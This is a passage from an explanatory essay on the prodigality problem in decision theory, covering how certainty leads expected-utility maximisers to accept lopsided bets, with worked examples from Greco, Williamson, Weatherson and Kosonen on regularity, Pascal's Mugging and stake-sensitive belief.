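# The prodigality problem: certainty, lopsided bets and soft updating

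## What is the prodigality problem?

The prodigality problem is an objection in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. An agent that is certain of something gives no weight to what would happen if it were wrong. If it also maximises expected utility, the standard rule of choice, it will risk any loss for any gain, however small, when betting on what it is certain of. Philosophers raised the objection against theories on which an agent should treat whatever it knows as certain, but the calculation is the same wherever the certainty comes from.

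Daniel Greco gives an everyday example in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (2015). Someone asks him the time, and he looks at the corner of his computer screen and answers without hesitation that it is 9:55. He believes this as firmly as people believe most things. Then someone asks whether he will bet his life on it for the chance to win a penny. He declines, although the screen still shows 9:55, and admits that the clock might be a little fast or slow, or might have missed the change to daylight saving time.

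Like him, nearly everyone would decline the bet. But a penny is worth having, and he loses nothing by betting if it is 9:55, so refusing makes sense only if he gives some weight to the possibility that the clock is wrong. An agent that is certain of the time gives that possibility no weight.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

People believe some things more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls the strength of a belief a credence. Credences run from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. According to a popular doctrine called probabilism, a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. For example, someone about to roll a die should not be more confident of a six than of an even number, because six is even. The laws also require the credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1, so someone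 who is certain that it is 9:55 must have credence 0 that it is any other time.

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their credence that it will occur, then adds the results. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Fassio and Gao illustrate the rule with roulette in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?* (2021), letting dollars stand in for utility. A player can bet $1 on one of 38 numbers, and the wheel pays $10 if that number comes up. The bet is worth $10 × 1/38 − $1, or about −$0.74. Keeping the dollar is worth $0, so the player should keep it.

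Whether a bet is worth taking depends as much on your credences as on your utilities. In an example from *Probability as a Guide to Life* (1997), Alma puts up £2 against your £1, and you take all the money if a coin lands heads. If your credence in heads is p, the bet's expected value in pounds is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one third. Someone who thinks the coin is fair should therefore accept the bet, while someone who suspects a bias and gives heads only one chance in four should decline it.

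The usual rule for learning is conditionalisation. On learning some proposition E, an agent replaces its credence in every proposition X with its earlier credence in X given E, which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). When X is E itself, the new credence is P(E)/P(E), which is 1, so whatever the agent learns in this way becomes certain. In the clock example, the result therefore depends on what exactly Greco learns when he looks at the screen. If he learns that it is 9:55, his credence in every other time drops to 0. If he learns only that the screen shows 9:55, he becomes certain of the reading but may still have a little doubt about the time.

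Certainty of this kind is also permanent if credences change only by conditionalisation. Suppose an agent has credence 1 in a proposition K and then learns F. Because the agent has credence 0 that K is false, its credence in "K and F" equals its credence in F. Its new credence in K is the first divided by the second, which is again 1.

### The arithmetic of a lopsided bet

A lopsided bet offers a small gain if a proposition is true and threatens a far larger loss if it is false. Let the gain be g, the loss L, the proposition K and the agent's credence in K p. The bet is worth

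pg − (1 − p)L

and declining is worth 0. The agent accepts when pg is greater than (1 − p)L. Writing d for the agent's doubt, 1 − p, turns this into (1 − d)g > dL, and rearranging gives the condition for accepting:

d < g/(g + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even doubt. An agent takes the bet only if its doubt is below this value. At p = 1 the agent has no doubt, so it takes the bet for any positive gain and any finite loss. The term containing L is then zero, and the bet is worth g however large L is.

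In the clock example, let the penny be 0.01 and let 10,000,000 stand for a life. The break-even doubt is then 0.01/10,000,000.01, or about one in a billion. An agent with credence 0.999999 values the bet at 0.00999999 − 10, or about −9.99, while an agent with credence 1 values it at +0.01. The table also gives, for each credence, the largest loss the agent would risk for a penny.

| Credence that it is 9:55 | Value of the bet | Largest loss the agent would risk for 0.01 |
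|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about −100,000 | about 1 |
| 0.999999 | about −9.99 | about 10,000 |
| 1 minus one in a billion | about 0 | about 10 million |
| 1 minus one in a trillion | about +0.01 | about 10 billion |
| 1 | +0.01 | no limit |

An agent with a one-in-a-trillion doubt also accepts Greco's bet, so an agent need not be certain to risk an enormous loss for pennies. But an agent with any credence below 1 will refuse if the possible loss is large enough, while an agent with credence 1 will accept however large it is, as the last cell of the table shows.

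Certainty also removes the motive for checking. Suppose Greco could consult a perfectly reliable second clock before deciding whether to bet. If he had a one-in-a-million doubt about the time, he would refuse the bet without the second clock and get nothing. With it, he could accept whenever it confirmed the time, so he should be willing to pay almost a penny to consult it. An agent with credence 1 expects the second clock to agree and expects to win the penny anyway, so it should pay nothing.

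In *How to act on what you know*, Heil (2024) works through a milder case from the philosopher Baron Reed. A researcher studying stress and memory asks a participant questions about Roman history. Each right answer brings a jelly bean, each wrong answer brings an extremely painful electric shock, and silence brings nothing. The first question is when Julius Caesar was born. The participant knows that it was 100 BC, and is confident but not absolutely certain. Heil sets the value of the jelly bean at 1 and the shock at −1000. If the date has probability 1, answering has an expected value of 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1000) = 1, so the participant should answer. But answering has a positive expected value only if the chance of error is below 1/1001, so someone whose memory for dates fails even once in five hundred times should stay silent.

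Reed's participant feels some doubt, but on the theory Heil is examining, the probabilities in the calculation depend on what she knows rather than how sure she feels. A date she knows therefore gets probability 1.

The two cases use the same arithmetic to argue for different things. Greco's clock case is about what credence someone actually has. An agent with credence 1 would take the bet, he does not take it, so his credence must be below 1. This argument is common enough among philosophers to have a name, the "betting worry", and it is used against the view that believing something outright means having credence 1 in it. The jelly bean case is about what someone ought to do. The theory recommends that the participant answer, but answering looks foolish, so something is wrong with the theory. A defender can respond to the clock case by conceding that people are rarely certain, but that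 concession does not help a theory that sets the probability to 1 on other grounds.

### Why risk aversion does not help

It is natural to suspect that the calculation has simply left out caution. Most people are averse to risk, and economists represent this by letting utility grow more slowly than money, so that a large loss hurts out of proportion to its size. Let u be the utility of wealth and w the agent's present wealth. The agent accepts the bet when

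p·u(w + g) + (1 − p)·u(w − L) > u(w).

An uncertain agent's decision depends heavily on the shape of u. In the clock example, making the loss a thousand times worse lowers the break-even doubt from one in a billion to one in a trillion. At p = 1, however, the value of u at w − L, which was the source of all the agent's caution, drops out of the condition. This leaves u(w + g) > u(w), which holds for anyone who prefers more money to less.

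Some decision theories apply caution to the probabilities instead. They shrink the probability of the better outcome, for instance by squaring it. At credence 0.999999, squaring roughly doubles the effective doubt, and the value of the clock bet falls from −9.99 to −19.99. But these theories leave a probability of 1 unchanged, so the certain agent still accepts the bet.

The problem also arises without multiplying by zero. A much weaker rule than maximising expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as Dominance, requires an action only if it has the highest utility in every possible state of the world. If the possible states are K and not-K, Dominance requires neither accepting nor declining a lopsided bet, since accepting is better if K is true and declining is better if it is false. Fassio and Gao describe a stricter version of knowledge-based decision theory,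 due to the philosopher Brian Weatherson, that excludes any state that the agent knows does not obtain. For an agent that knows K, this excludes not-K. Accepting is then best in every remaining state, so even Dominance requires it.

### Being right is not enough

Greco's clock was probably correct, so if he had taken the bet, he would very likely have won a penny, and it may not be obvious why taking it would have been a mistake. The usual answer is that a bad choice can still turn out well. In a standard case that Fassio and Gao discuss, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, rising water threatens both, and the rescuers do not know which shaft holds the men. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft completely. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten die if they block the wrong one, and one dies if they block neither. Blocking a shaft at random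 saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine. A rescuer who guesses right saves all ten, but she still chose badly, because there was an even chance that all ten would die.

The lesson also applies to true beliefs, as Weatherson (2024) argues in *Interests*, a chapter of his book *Knowledge*. His example is a character called Anisa, who has read in a good book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which it did. In a game for money, she makes a play that depends on the date, though she has no need to. Good books contain mistakes and memory falters, so she takes a risk, and she gets no compensation for it. Weatherson calls this irrational, although her belief is true and she loses nothing by it.

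A defender of certainty can object that the miners' rescuer was guessing, whereas Anisa had the date from a reliable source, and that if she knew it, there was no chance she was wrong. I find it hard to see how this settles the matter, given a bet that the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson devised and Heil reports.

Heil reports a bet from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The taker wins a carrot if a complicated formula of logic is false, and dies under torture if it is true. The formula is a logical falsehood, so it cannot be true. Williamson thinks few reasonable people would accept the bet, even after working out the truth-table, because the penalty for a mistake in the working is too high.

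They worry that they may have made a mistake, and that risk remains even if what they bet on is true. The example also shows that the problem extends beyond decision theories that give knowledge a special role. The laws of probability give every logical truth probability 1, so an orthodox decision theory also recommends taking the bet.

An agent may well win a single lopsided bet. But if it accepts one bet because it is certain, it will accept the next for the same reason. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson 2009) discusses this kind of situation, in which many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose that one in a thousand of the propositions an agent treats as certain is false, and that the errors are independent. After a thousand bets on Greco's terms, the chance that the agent has bet on at least one false proposition is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A thousand wins would bring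 in 10, while a single loss costs 10,000,000, which would take a billion wins to recover.

The agent cannot predict this from its own credences. It has credence 0 in each of the thousand possible failures, and these add up to 0, so it is as certain of winning every bet in the series as of winning any one. When it does lose, it cannot update by conditionalisation, because it gave the loss credence 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero.

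### Where the name comes from

A prodigal is someone who spends recklessly. The name of the problem comes from Greco's chapter "Probability and Prodigality", published in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* in 2013. He had presented the material in 2010 at MIT and at the Australian National University, where the talk was titled "Acting on Knowledge".

Greco's chapter is part of a dispute over which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Fassio and Gao quote a passage from it about a man who is completely convinced that Martians are conspiring against him, and who buys large quantities of tin foil to make hats against their mind-scrambling rays. His credences may be perfectly coherent, and the hats may maximise expected utility by his lights, yet there is a natural sense in which he is irrational. Knowledge-based decision theory addresses this by replacing his credences with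 probabilities conditional on what he knows. He does not know of any Martian conspiracy, so he no longer has a case for making the hats. The drawback is that everything he does know, even the colour of his shirt, gets probability 1. Fassio and Gao count Greco's chapter among the critical discussions of the theory.

In *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (2017), Moritz Schulz credits Greco with the name and says that a theory that gives probability 1 to so much will incline people to stake all they have on anything they know. His remedy is to require a more demanding kind of knowledge when the stakes are larger. The worry is older than the name, since Williamson published the carrot bet in 2005. Greco went on to defend certainty in a 2015 paper, which argues that outright belief requires credence 1 and sets out to answer the objection raised by the bet on the clock.

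## Why treat anything as certain?

The standard rule for learning produces certainty automatically, even though Greco's bet makes certainty look like a mistake. Greco and others argue that people need certainty to speak, reason and plan as they do. Certainty also protects an agent from bets in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs everything else.

### How learning produces certainty

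An agent that learns only by conditionalising becomes certain of its evidence and stays certain, so it can never correct a mistake about that evidence. Suppose the computer shows 9:55. Either that is the right time, or the computer missed the change to daylight saving time and it is really 10:55. Each of the other clocks in the building shows one of these two times, with an independent 99% chance of being right. If an agent with credence 0.999 in 9:55 sees a clock showing 10:55, its credence falls to about 0.91. A second clock showing 10:55 lowers it to about 0.09. An agent that has conditionalised on its being 9:55 keeps credence 1 and concludes that both clocks are wrong, and it would still have credence 1 after seeing a hundred more clocks that showed 10:55.

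Such an agent also cannot forget. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that an ideal agent of this kind would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life.

The best-known defence of conditionalisation is a Dutch book argument, which shows that an agent that plans to revise its credences in some other way will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Petra Kosonen quotes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), explained that the problem is that such an agent has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that it might meet a clever bookmaker. But the argument assumes that the agent learns some proposition for certain. It does not establish whether an agent can do so by glancing at a clock.

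One could try to save conditionalisation by being certain only of something more modest, such as how the screen looks. Greco doubts that we would ever reach a belief modest enough. With enough at stake, a person might back away from a belief about which words a friend uttered, and in unusual cases even from a belief about which words he thought he heard. Richard Jeffrey's alternative rule lets experience change an agent's credences without making anything certain, so conditionalisation gives a reason for certainty only to those who have some ground for preferring it to Jeffrey's rule.

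### Evidence as knowledge

If learning makes evidence certain, it matters what counts as evidence. In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Timothy Williamson argues that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. This view is appealing partly because people use evidence to rule things out. A detective who knows that the butler was in Paris can discard every theory on which he fired the shot in London. If she merely had good reason to believe he was in Paris, and he was in London after all, she might discard the true theory.

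Williamson defines a proposition's evidential probability for a person as its probability given everything she knows. Anything she knows therefore has evidential probability 1. That includes the look of the screen and, if she knows it, the time on the clock.

These certainties need not be permanent, unlike those of an ordinary conditionaliser. Williamson starts each time from the same initial probabilities, rather than yesterday's, and conditionalises them on what the person knows now. If she forgets something, or misleading evidence destroys her knowledge of it, it drops out of her evidence and its probability can fall below 1. Someone who saw two clocks showing 10:55 could therefore come to doubt the computer again. But as long as she knows the time, the possibility that she is wrong about it has no weight in her choices.

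*Giving your knowledge half a chance* raises a different difficulty, using a case in which you know that someone will flip one thousand fair coins tomorrow, each independently of the rest. The paper argues that, conditional on what you know, the probability of tails is almost 1 for any coin that will in fact land tails and almost 0 for any coin that will land heads, rather than the one half that most people would assign to each. If that is right, nobody could bet by these probabilities, because nobody can tell today which coins have the high ones. The result makes evidential probability a doubtful guide to action, though it does not show that evidence is something other than knowledge.

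### Greco's case for certainty

Greco's argument is about outright belief, which feels from the inside like knowing. This is different from the common use of "I believe" as a hedge, as in "The bank is open on Saturdays, I believe." Greco argues that outright belief requires credence 1, because this would explain several things that are otherwise hard to explain.

One reason to treat some things as certain comes from how people make assertions. "More likely than not, P", "very probably, P", "with at least 99% probability, P" and plain "P" sound increasingly confident. If P is the claim that your ticket will lose a large lottery, the first three are acceptable but plain "P" is not, even though the chance of losing may be far above 99%. Greco suggests that people should assert only what they know. Knowing requires outright belief, so if outright belief requires credence 1, ticket-holders should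 not assert that they will lose. A theory that requires only some high credence below 1 for belief has to explain why they still should not assert it when the lottery is large enough for their credence to pass that threshold.

Treating beliefs as certain also explains why they should be consistent. If belief required only a credence of 0.99, then in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, you could believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win. Those beliefs cannot all be true. Requiring credence 1 prevents this, because if each belief has no chance of being false, the beliefs together have probability 1 and so cannot contradict each other.

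The same arithmetic lets people reason freely from what they believe. If two premises each have a credence just above 0.99, the laws of probability guarantee only that a conclusion that follows from them has a credence above 0.98. With a hundred such premises, they guarantee almost nothing. If the premises all have credence 1, the conclusion does too, however many premises there are.

However, a person who is certain of each of a thousand things must also be certain that none of them is false. Few sensible people would claim this about a thousand of their own beliefs, so the explanation of consistency requires a confidence that itself looks unreasonable.

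Greco's more general argument starts from the limits of human thinking. He takes up a suggestion by Richard Holton and other philosophers that people believe things outright to ignore most of what might happen. A person planning an afternoon in the park does not consider whether the park still exists. Her beliefs reduce the possibilities to a few, such as rain and sunshine. She then needs credences in these, perhaps 0.4 and 0.6, to decide whether to take an umbrella. On this view, her credences cover only the possibilities that her beliefs leave open. Anything she believes is true in all of those, so it automatically gets probability 1.

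Somebody with a finite memory might want to treat some propositions as certain because doing so leaves fewer credences to store. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a robot with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions. To record a credence for every combination of them being true or false, it needs 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If it treated 40 of the propositions as certainly true or certainly false, it would need only 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

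But the same textbook also describes ways to save memory without ruling anything out. Warm weather may make both open windows and people on the street more likely, but once you know that it is warm, an open window gives you no further evidence about the street. Networks of probabilities use this kind of independence to store fewer numbers. If each of the 50 propositions depends directly on at most two others, a network needs at most 200 numbers, none of which has to be 0 or 1. The textbook adds that such savings are usually not enough, so a real system must ignore something. That is a good reason to leave most possibilities out of most calculations, but a weaker reason to leave out the same possibility when a life depends on it. Greco himself holds that certainty about the time lapses when someone offers the bet.

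### Offers of vast value

Kosonen uses a case called Pascal's Mugging to illustrate another attraction of ignoring remote possibilities. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. He is almost certainly lying. But if your credence in his story is above 0, he can keep offering more days, and unless your credence shrinks as fast as his promise grows, the expected utility of paying eventually becomes positive. In Kosonen's later essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the same reasoning favours a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives over saving one life for certain, because the gamble saves ten lives on average.

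One response is to treat very small probabilities as 0. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century for the St Petersburg game. In that game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss, so the expected value is infinite. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose a threshold, conditionalise on no outcome less probable than that occurring, and then maximise expected utility. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in ten thousand, which was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in two quadrillion.

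Buffon's threshold easily solves the mugger problem. Suppose the mugger asks for 10 and promises 10¹⁸ happy days worth 100 each, and your credence in his story is one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸). The promise then adds 10¹⁸ × 100 × 10⁻¹⁸ = 100 to the expected value of paying. Subtracting the 10 leaves 90, so without the threshold you should pay. With the threshold, you ignore the promise, so paying has an expected value of −10 and you should keep your money.

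We can apply the same rule to Greco's bet, using the earlier values of 0.01 for the penny and 10,000,000 for a life. If your doubt about the time is one in a million, it is also below Buffon's threshold.

| Offer | Probability of the large outcome | Expected value | Expected value with Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the mugger 10 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | +90 | −10 |
| Bet your life for a penny | 1 in 1,000,000 | about −9.99 | +0.01 |

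The rule that saves you 10 from the mugger now leads you to stake your life for a penny, because you choose as if you were certain of the time when you are not.

A lower threshold helps with the clock. With Monton's threshold, a penny bet you accept will lose money on average only if the possible loss is more than 20 trillion, or two million times the value given to a life here. But a lower threshold also means taking more muggers seriously. If you gave a mugger's story a probability of one in a quadrillion, that would be above Monton's threshold, and you would have to take the promise seriously. However low the threshold, as long as it is above 0, an agent with a doubt d below it will risk any loss for a gain of g, even when the loss is greater than g(1 − d)/d and the bet therefore has a negative expected value.

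Ignoring remote gains but not remote losses would still leave you vulnerable to the mugger. He could threaten you with a thousand quadrillion days of misery instead of promising happy ones, and you would pay him to avoid them.

Thresholds also make choices depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose your doubt about the clock is one in a thousand, which is above Buffon's threshold, and you divide it equally among a hundred ways the clock might be wrong. Each has a probability of one in a hundred thousand, so you ignore them all and accept the bet. Kosonen discusses a fix that counts outcomes with the same utility as one outcome. This works here because you die whichever way the clock is wrong, but it would not help if each way led to a slightly different loss.

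Knowledge can take the place of a threshold. In what Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting, you first conditionalise on everything you know and then maximise expected utility. If you know that the mugger will deliver nothing, you give his promise no weight. But if you know that it is 9:55, you also give no weight to the possible loss of your life, so you evaluate the two offers just as in the last column of the table.

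A mugger could replace his magic with a fair lottery at equally long odds, so knowledge-based discounting can handle every such offer only if people can know that a lottery ticket will lose. Greco's argument from assertion relies on people not believing outright that a ticket will lose. Using certainty both to explain assertion and to dismiss every long shot therefore requires opposite answers about whether people are certain that a ticket will lose.

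Kosonen shows that discounting by knowledge can also make a person pay for nothing. Suppose you have a lottery ticket that wins a modest prize if at least five of your numbers come up. A second ticket wins a large prize, but only if all seven do. You know that the second ticket will lose, but you don't know this about the first. If five of your numbers come up, someone will offer to swap your ticket for the second one. By then you will no longer know that it will lose, so you will accept. But today you regard the second ticket as worthless, so you pay to prevent the offer. You could have kept your ticket for free by refusing the swap.

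An agent can resist muggers without treating anything as certain. If there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the mugger cannot keep raising the value of his promise. The most common axioms for expected utility require such a limit. Kosonen also finds problems with this approach, and one is that a very high limit still permits choices much like paying the mugger. Limiting utilities does not solve the problem of lopsided bets, however, because an agent that is certain it will win a bet will still risk the worst possible outcome for a penny.

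### Regularity

The opposing view, regularity, requires an agent to give every contingent proposition it regards as possible a credence above 0, and so to give its negation a credence below 1.

The usual argument for regularity is about bets. Suppose an agent will pay up to what it thinks a ticket is worth, and the ticket pays 1 if K is true and nothing otherwise. With credence 1 in K, the agent will pay the full 1, which it gets back if K is true and loses if K is false. So it will accept a bet that it might lose and cannot win. With credence 0.999, it would pay at most 0.999, so it would gain at least 0.001 if K were true.

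A defender of certainty can reply that at a price of 1 the agent is indifferent and could use the remaining possibility to break the tie. The agent would then decline the ticket, because keeping the money is never worse and might be better. Kosonen shows that this tie-breaker conflicts with Continuity, another standard axiom. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is also better than Y. Let Y be 1 for certain, Z be nothing, and X be the same as Y except that it pays an extra 1 in a state with probability 0. The tie-breaker makes X better than Y, but any gamble between X and Z with some chance of Z has an expected value below 1 and is therefore worse than Y.

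The tie-breaker would not help with Greco's bet anyway, because the penny makes accepting strictly better than declining for an agent that is certain of the time.

However, regularity does not require any particular amount of doubt, so the agent with a one-in-a-trillion doubt satisfies it and still accepts Greco's bet. Regularity also conflicts with conditionalisation, which makes an agent certain of contingent evidence whenever it learns something. An agent can satisfy regularity throughout its life only by learning in some other way.

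Greco considers a more cautious version of the view, on which never being certain is an ideal that limited people cannot reach. He doubts that this ideal makes sense. An agent that never rules anything out, and never has to add a new possibility, must have considered every possibility from the start. But scientists sometimes think of theories that nobody had considered before, and there may be no complete list of possible theories. An agent can partly guard against this by giving some credence to "none of the possibilities I have listed". That is enough to decide whether to bet on a clock, but it gives no guidance on what else to expect if all the listed possibilities are false.

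### An infinite run of heads

The best-known technical objection to regularity concerns cases with infinitely many possibilities. Suppose a process picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random. Fewer than ten of these numbers can each have a probability above one tenth, since ten of them would bring the total above 1. Fewer than a hundred can each have a probability above one hundredth, and so on. The numbers with positive ordinary probabilities can therefore be put in a numbered list, but there are too many real numbers between 0 and 1 to list. The rest must have probability 0, although any of them could come up.

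Supporters of regularity have tried to defend it with infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Williamson argued in 2007 that this defence fails. In his example, a fair coin is tossed once a second for ever, and x is the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, so x is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair coin tosses, starting a second later, so Williamson concludes that their probability of all landing heads must also be x. Then x = x/2, which is true only if x is 0, because half of any positive number, even an infinitesimal, is smaller than the whole.

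In reply, Colin Howson's *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* (2019) denies that the two events are alike. Only one complete sequence of results has heads on every toss, but two have heads on every toss after the first, because the first may be heads or tails. If every sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, heads on every toss after the first is twice as probable as heads on every toss. The coin's fairness requires the same ratio, so there is no contradiction. Howson adds that mathematicians had constructed consistent probabilities of this kind long before Williamson's paper. One construction treats the series as having an infinite whole number of tosses, η, and gives each sequence the probability 2^(−η).

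I think Howson is right that infinitesimals are consistent, but this does not fully answer Williamson. Williamson's premise was that the starting time of an endless series should not affect its probability, and Howson has to reject that. He is willing to do so because the difference is only infinitesimal, too small to matter in physics. We therefore have to choose between regularity and exact indifference to the starting time. Howson defends the consistency of regularity but finds few good arguments for it.

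This dispute makes little difference to lopsided bets. The break-even doubt, g/(g + L), is an ordinary positive number for any finite gain and loss, so every infinitesimal is smaller than it. An agent with an infinitesimal doubt about the time therefore accepts every finite lopsided bet, just as an agent with no doubt does. Regularity limits what an agent will risk only if the agent's doubts are ordinary numbers.

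An agent can have small doubts about everyday matters even when there are infinitely many possibilities. A clock is either right or wrong, and the agent can divide its credence between the two however it likes. Even if the clock might be slow by any of infinitely many amounts, each with probability 0, the agent can still have a credence of one in a million that the clock is slow at all, and refuse to bet its life against a penny that the clock is right.

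## Can certainty lapse when the bet changes?

Greco believes outright that it is 9:55, which on his theory means having credence 1, yet he refuses to bet his life on it. He reconciles the two by saying that the offer changes what he believes. He is certain of the time when asked, but when someone proposes the bet, it occurs to him that the clock might be slow, and his credence falls below 1. Roger Clarke defended this answer in a 2013 paper, "Belief Is Credence One (In Context)", and called it sensitivism, the view that belief is certainty and that what a person believes varies with the situation, including the bets on offer.

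People could then be certain of most things most of the time and still refuse ruinous bets. But this solves the prodigality problem only if certainty lapses whenever it would be dangerous and enough doubt replaces it.

### How an offer creates doubt

Greco calls a possibility live if a person's beliefs leave it open. Before the offer, the only live possibility about the time is that it is 9:55. The offer makes others live. If Greco gives these a combined credence of one in a million, the value of the bet falls from +0.01 to about −9.99. He maximises expected utility both before and after the offer, but over different sets of live possibilities.

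Greco offers independent reasons to think that beliefs vary with the task at hand, since the proposal can otherwise look like a trick to save the theory. One is an example from the philosopher Jack Marley-Payne. A tennis player, Serena, can plan a rally that wrong-foots her opponent, but she cannot explain what she did and may even describe it wrongly. Marley-Payne argues that there is no simple answer to whether she believes a cross-court shot will work. She believes it for the purpose of playing, but not for talking about her play. Greco suggests that someone could likewise believe it is 9:55 for most purposes, but not for the purpose of betting his life.

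Described this way, Greco's beliefs do not change when he hears the offer, because he never believed it was 9:55 for that purpose. He doubts that the difference between the two descriptions matters much. But he admits that Serena's beliefs do not depend on how much she could lose. Her case supports the idea that beliefs vary with the task, but leaves open whether a large possible loss can change them.

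Sensitivism eases a long-standing tension. Moss writes in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* that fully believing something seems incompatible with doubting it, yet an interesting kind of belief could hardly require the highest possible credence. If certainty can lapse, it is less demanding than it sounds, and people can have it about ordinary things. Beddor objects in *Unsettled Belief* that people often ascribe beliefs to someone who does not treat the matter as settled. Greco can accept this because he discusses only the strong kind of belief that feels like knowing.

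### Scrooge's dice game

In Greco's most detailed example, Huey, Dewey and Louie are playing a board game with a die, and Scrooge asks how it works. They explain that a player moves forward by the number on the die, from 1 to 6, and Louie assures him that those are the only possibilities. Scrooge then suggests a different game. If the die shows a number from 1 to 6, each of them gets a nickel. If it balances on an edge, they hand over all the money in their piggybanks and half their earnings for life.

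Louie wants to play, because dice never land on their edges and the nickel is free. Huey is less sure. He has never seen a die land on its edge, but that does not make it impossible. Dewey agrees with Huey that they would almost certainly win, but says that losing would be terrible.

To put numbers on this, suppose each of them would lose 1,000,000. Before Huey speaks, they give each face a credence of 1/6 and the edge no credence at all, so the game is worth 0.05 to each of them. The break-even doubt is 0.05/1,000,000.05, or about one in 20 million. If Huey's remark leads them to give the edge a credence of one in a million, the game is worth

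0.05 × 0.999999 − 1,000,000 × 0.000001,

or about −0.95, and they should refuse. Each face now has a credence of 0.999999/6, so the faces are still equally likely.

On the standard account of such conversations in the philosophy of language, due mainly to Robert Stalnaker, the people talking share a set of assumptions called the common ground. Plain assertions rule possibilities out, and the word "might" can bring them back in. When Huey says that the die might land on an edge and the others accept this, they stop assuming that it will not. Greco points out that one person could go through the same exchange silently. It would be odd if an offer could widen the possibilities that three people take seriously together but could not do the same for one person thinking alone.

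Huey's hesitation would make sense even if Scrooge's offer gave him no evidence about the dice. Someone might object that Scrooge would not propose the game unless he knew something about dice, so Greco adds that we can suppose Scrooge has never seen a die and only likes the lopsided payoffs.

But Louie hears the same offer as Huey and remains certain. Scrooge mentions the edge, yet Louie still sees a free nickel. If Louie had been playing alone, he would have accepted. The offer gives a person an occasion to doubt, but it doesn't guarantee that he will.

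### The surprise party

Certainty can also lapse when nobody offers a bet. In another of Greco's examples, you and he are going to a friend's party, and he has forgotten when it starts. You tell him it starts at 8. He has no reason to doubt you, so he becomes certain of it. Later he remembers that it is a surprise party, which makes it especially important to arrive before the guest of honour, and he decides to check the invitation.

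Greco describes the first change as ordinary conditionalisation. Remembering the surprise undoes it. The agent's credence that the starting time is 8 drops below 1, which explains why he checks. The memory is no evidence about the starting time. It only makes a mistake about the time more serious.

A simpler explanation, however, is that he was never certain. Suppose the party could start at 7:00, 7:30, 8:00, 8:30 or 9:00, and he initially finds these equally likely. You are right 95% of the time, and your mistakes are spread evenly over the other four times. If he conditionalises on your having said 8, his credence is 0.95 in 8 and 0.0125 in each other time. His credence that the party starts before 8 is therefore 0.025.

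Suppose he loses 0.5 units of utility by checking the invitation and 5 by arriving late at an ordinary party. Trusting you then has an expected loss of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125, so he should not check. If he would lose 100 by spoiling the surprise, trusting you has an expected loss of 2.5, so he should check. A steady credence of 0.95 explains both decisions.

What he does about the party therefore gives us no reason to prefer sensitivism. Greco prefers it on the grounds that people with limited minds could not keep and update credences over everything they might be wrong about.

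### Knowledge that depends on interests

Some philosophers hold that knowledge, as well as belief, depends on a person's practical situation. In a 2008 paper, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley combined this view with the rule that people should act only on what they know. Greco argues that the combination leads to sensitivism. If you no longer know the time once someone offers you a high-stakes bet, and you are reasonably good at following the rule, you must be able to stop relying on your belief about the time when you get the offer.

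Weatherson defends a related view in *Knowledge*, using the example of planning a dinner for friends. You start from what you know about your ingredients and your guests' tastes. If knowledge required absolute certainty, you would have almost nothing to start from. If it required a lower but fixed level of certainty, you might be just certain enough that a guest has no peanut allergy, but you should not take that for granted when a mistake could kill him. Weatherson concludes that the required level varies with how much it matters to be right and how hard it would be to find out more.

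The idea goes back at least to Philo of Larissa, who led Plato's Academy in the first century BCE. He thought that nobody knows anything, but that people can still act reasonably on persuasive impressions, and that how much evidence they need depends on what is at stake. Weatherson quotes an illustration by the historian Peter Adamson. You would follow another visitor's directions to see the giraffes at a zoo, but you would make extra sure the directions were right if you had five minutes to reach the giraffes and pay a ransom for your favourite.

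In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) bases his argument that knowledge varies with the bet on how people set out decisions. He imagines a student in an introductory class who wants to add to a simple betting problem the possibility that a vengeful God is about to end the world and will send everyone who chose the better bet to hell. He answers that we may leave a possibility out exactly when the chooser knows that it does not obtain. By this standard, a host who knows that her guest has no allergy may leave the allergy out, and she should serve the peanut dish if it is slightly tastier. If she should not serve it, then on this view she does not know that he has no allergy.

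### High stakes or long odds

Weatherson reports that Hawthorne and Stanley, in books published in 2004 and 2005, explained the loss of knowledge by high stakes. On that view, people lose knowledge when they could lose a great deal by relying on it. Weatherson thinks that long odds are responsible instead. Suppose a risky choice gains G if p is true and loses L if it is false, compared with a safe choice. Taking the risk is worthwhile only if

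Pr(p)/(1 − Pr(p)) > L/G.

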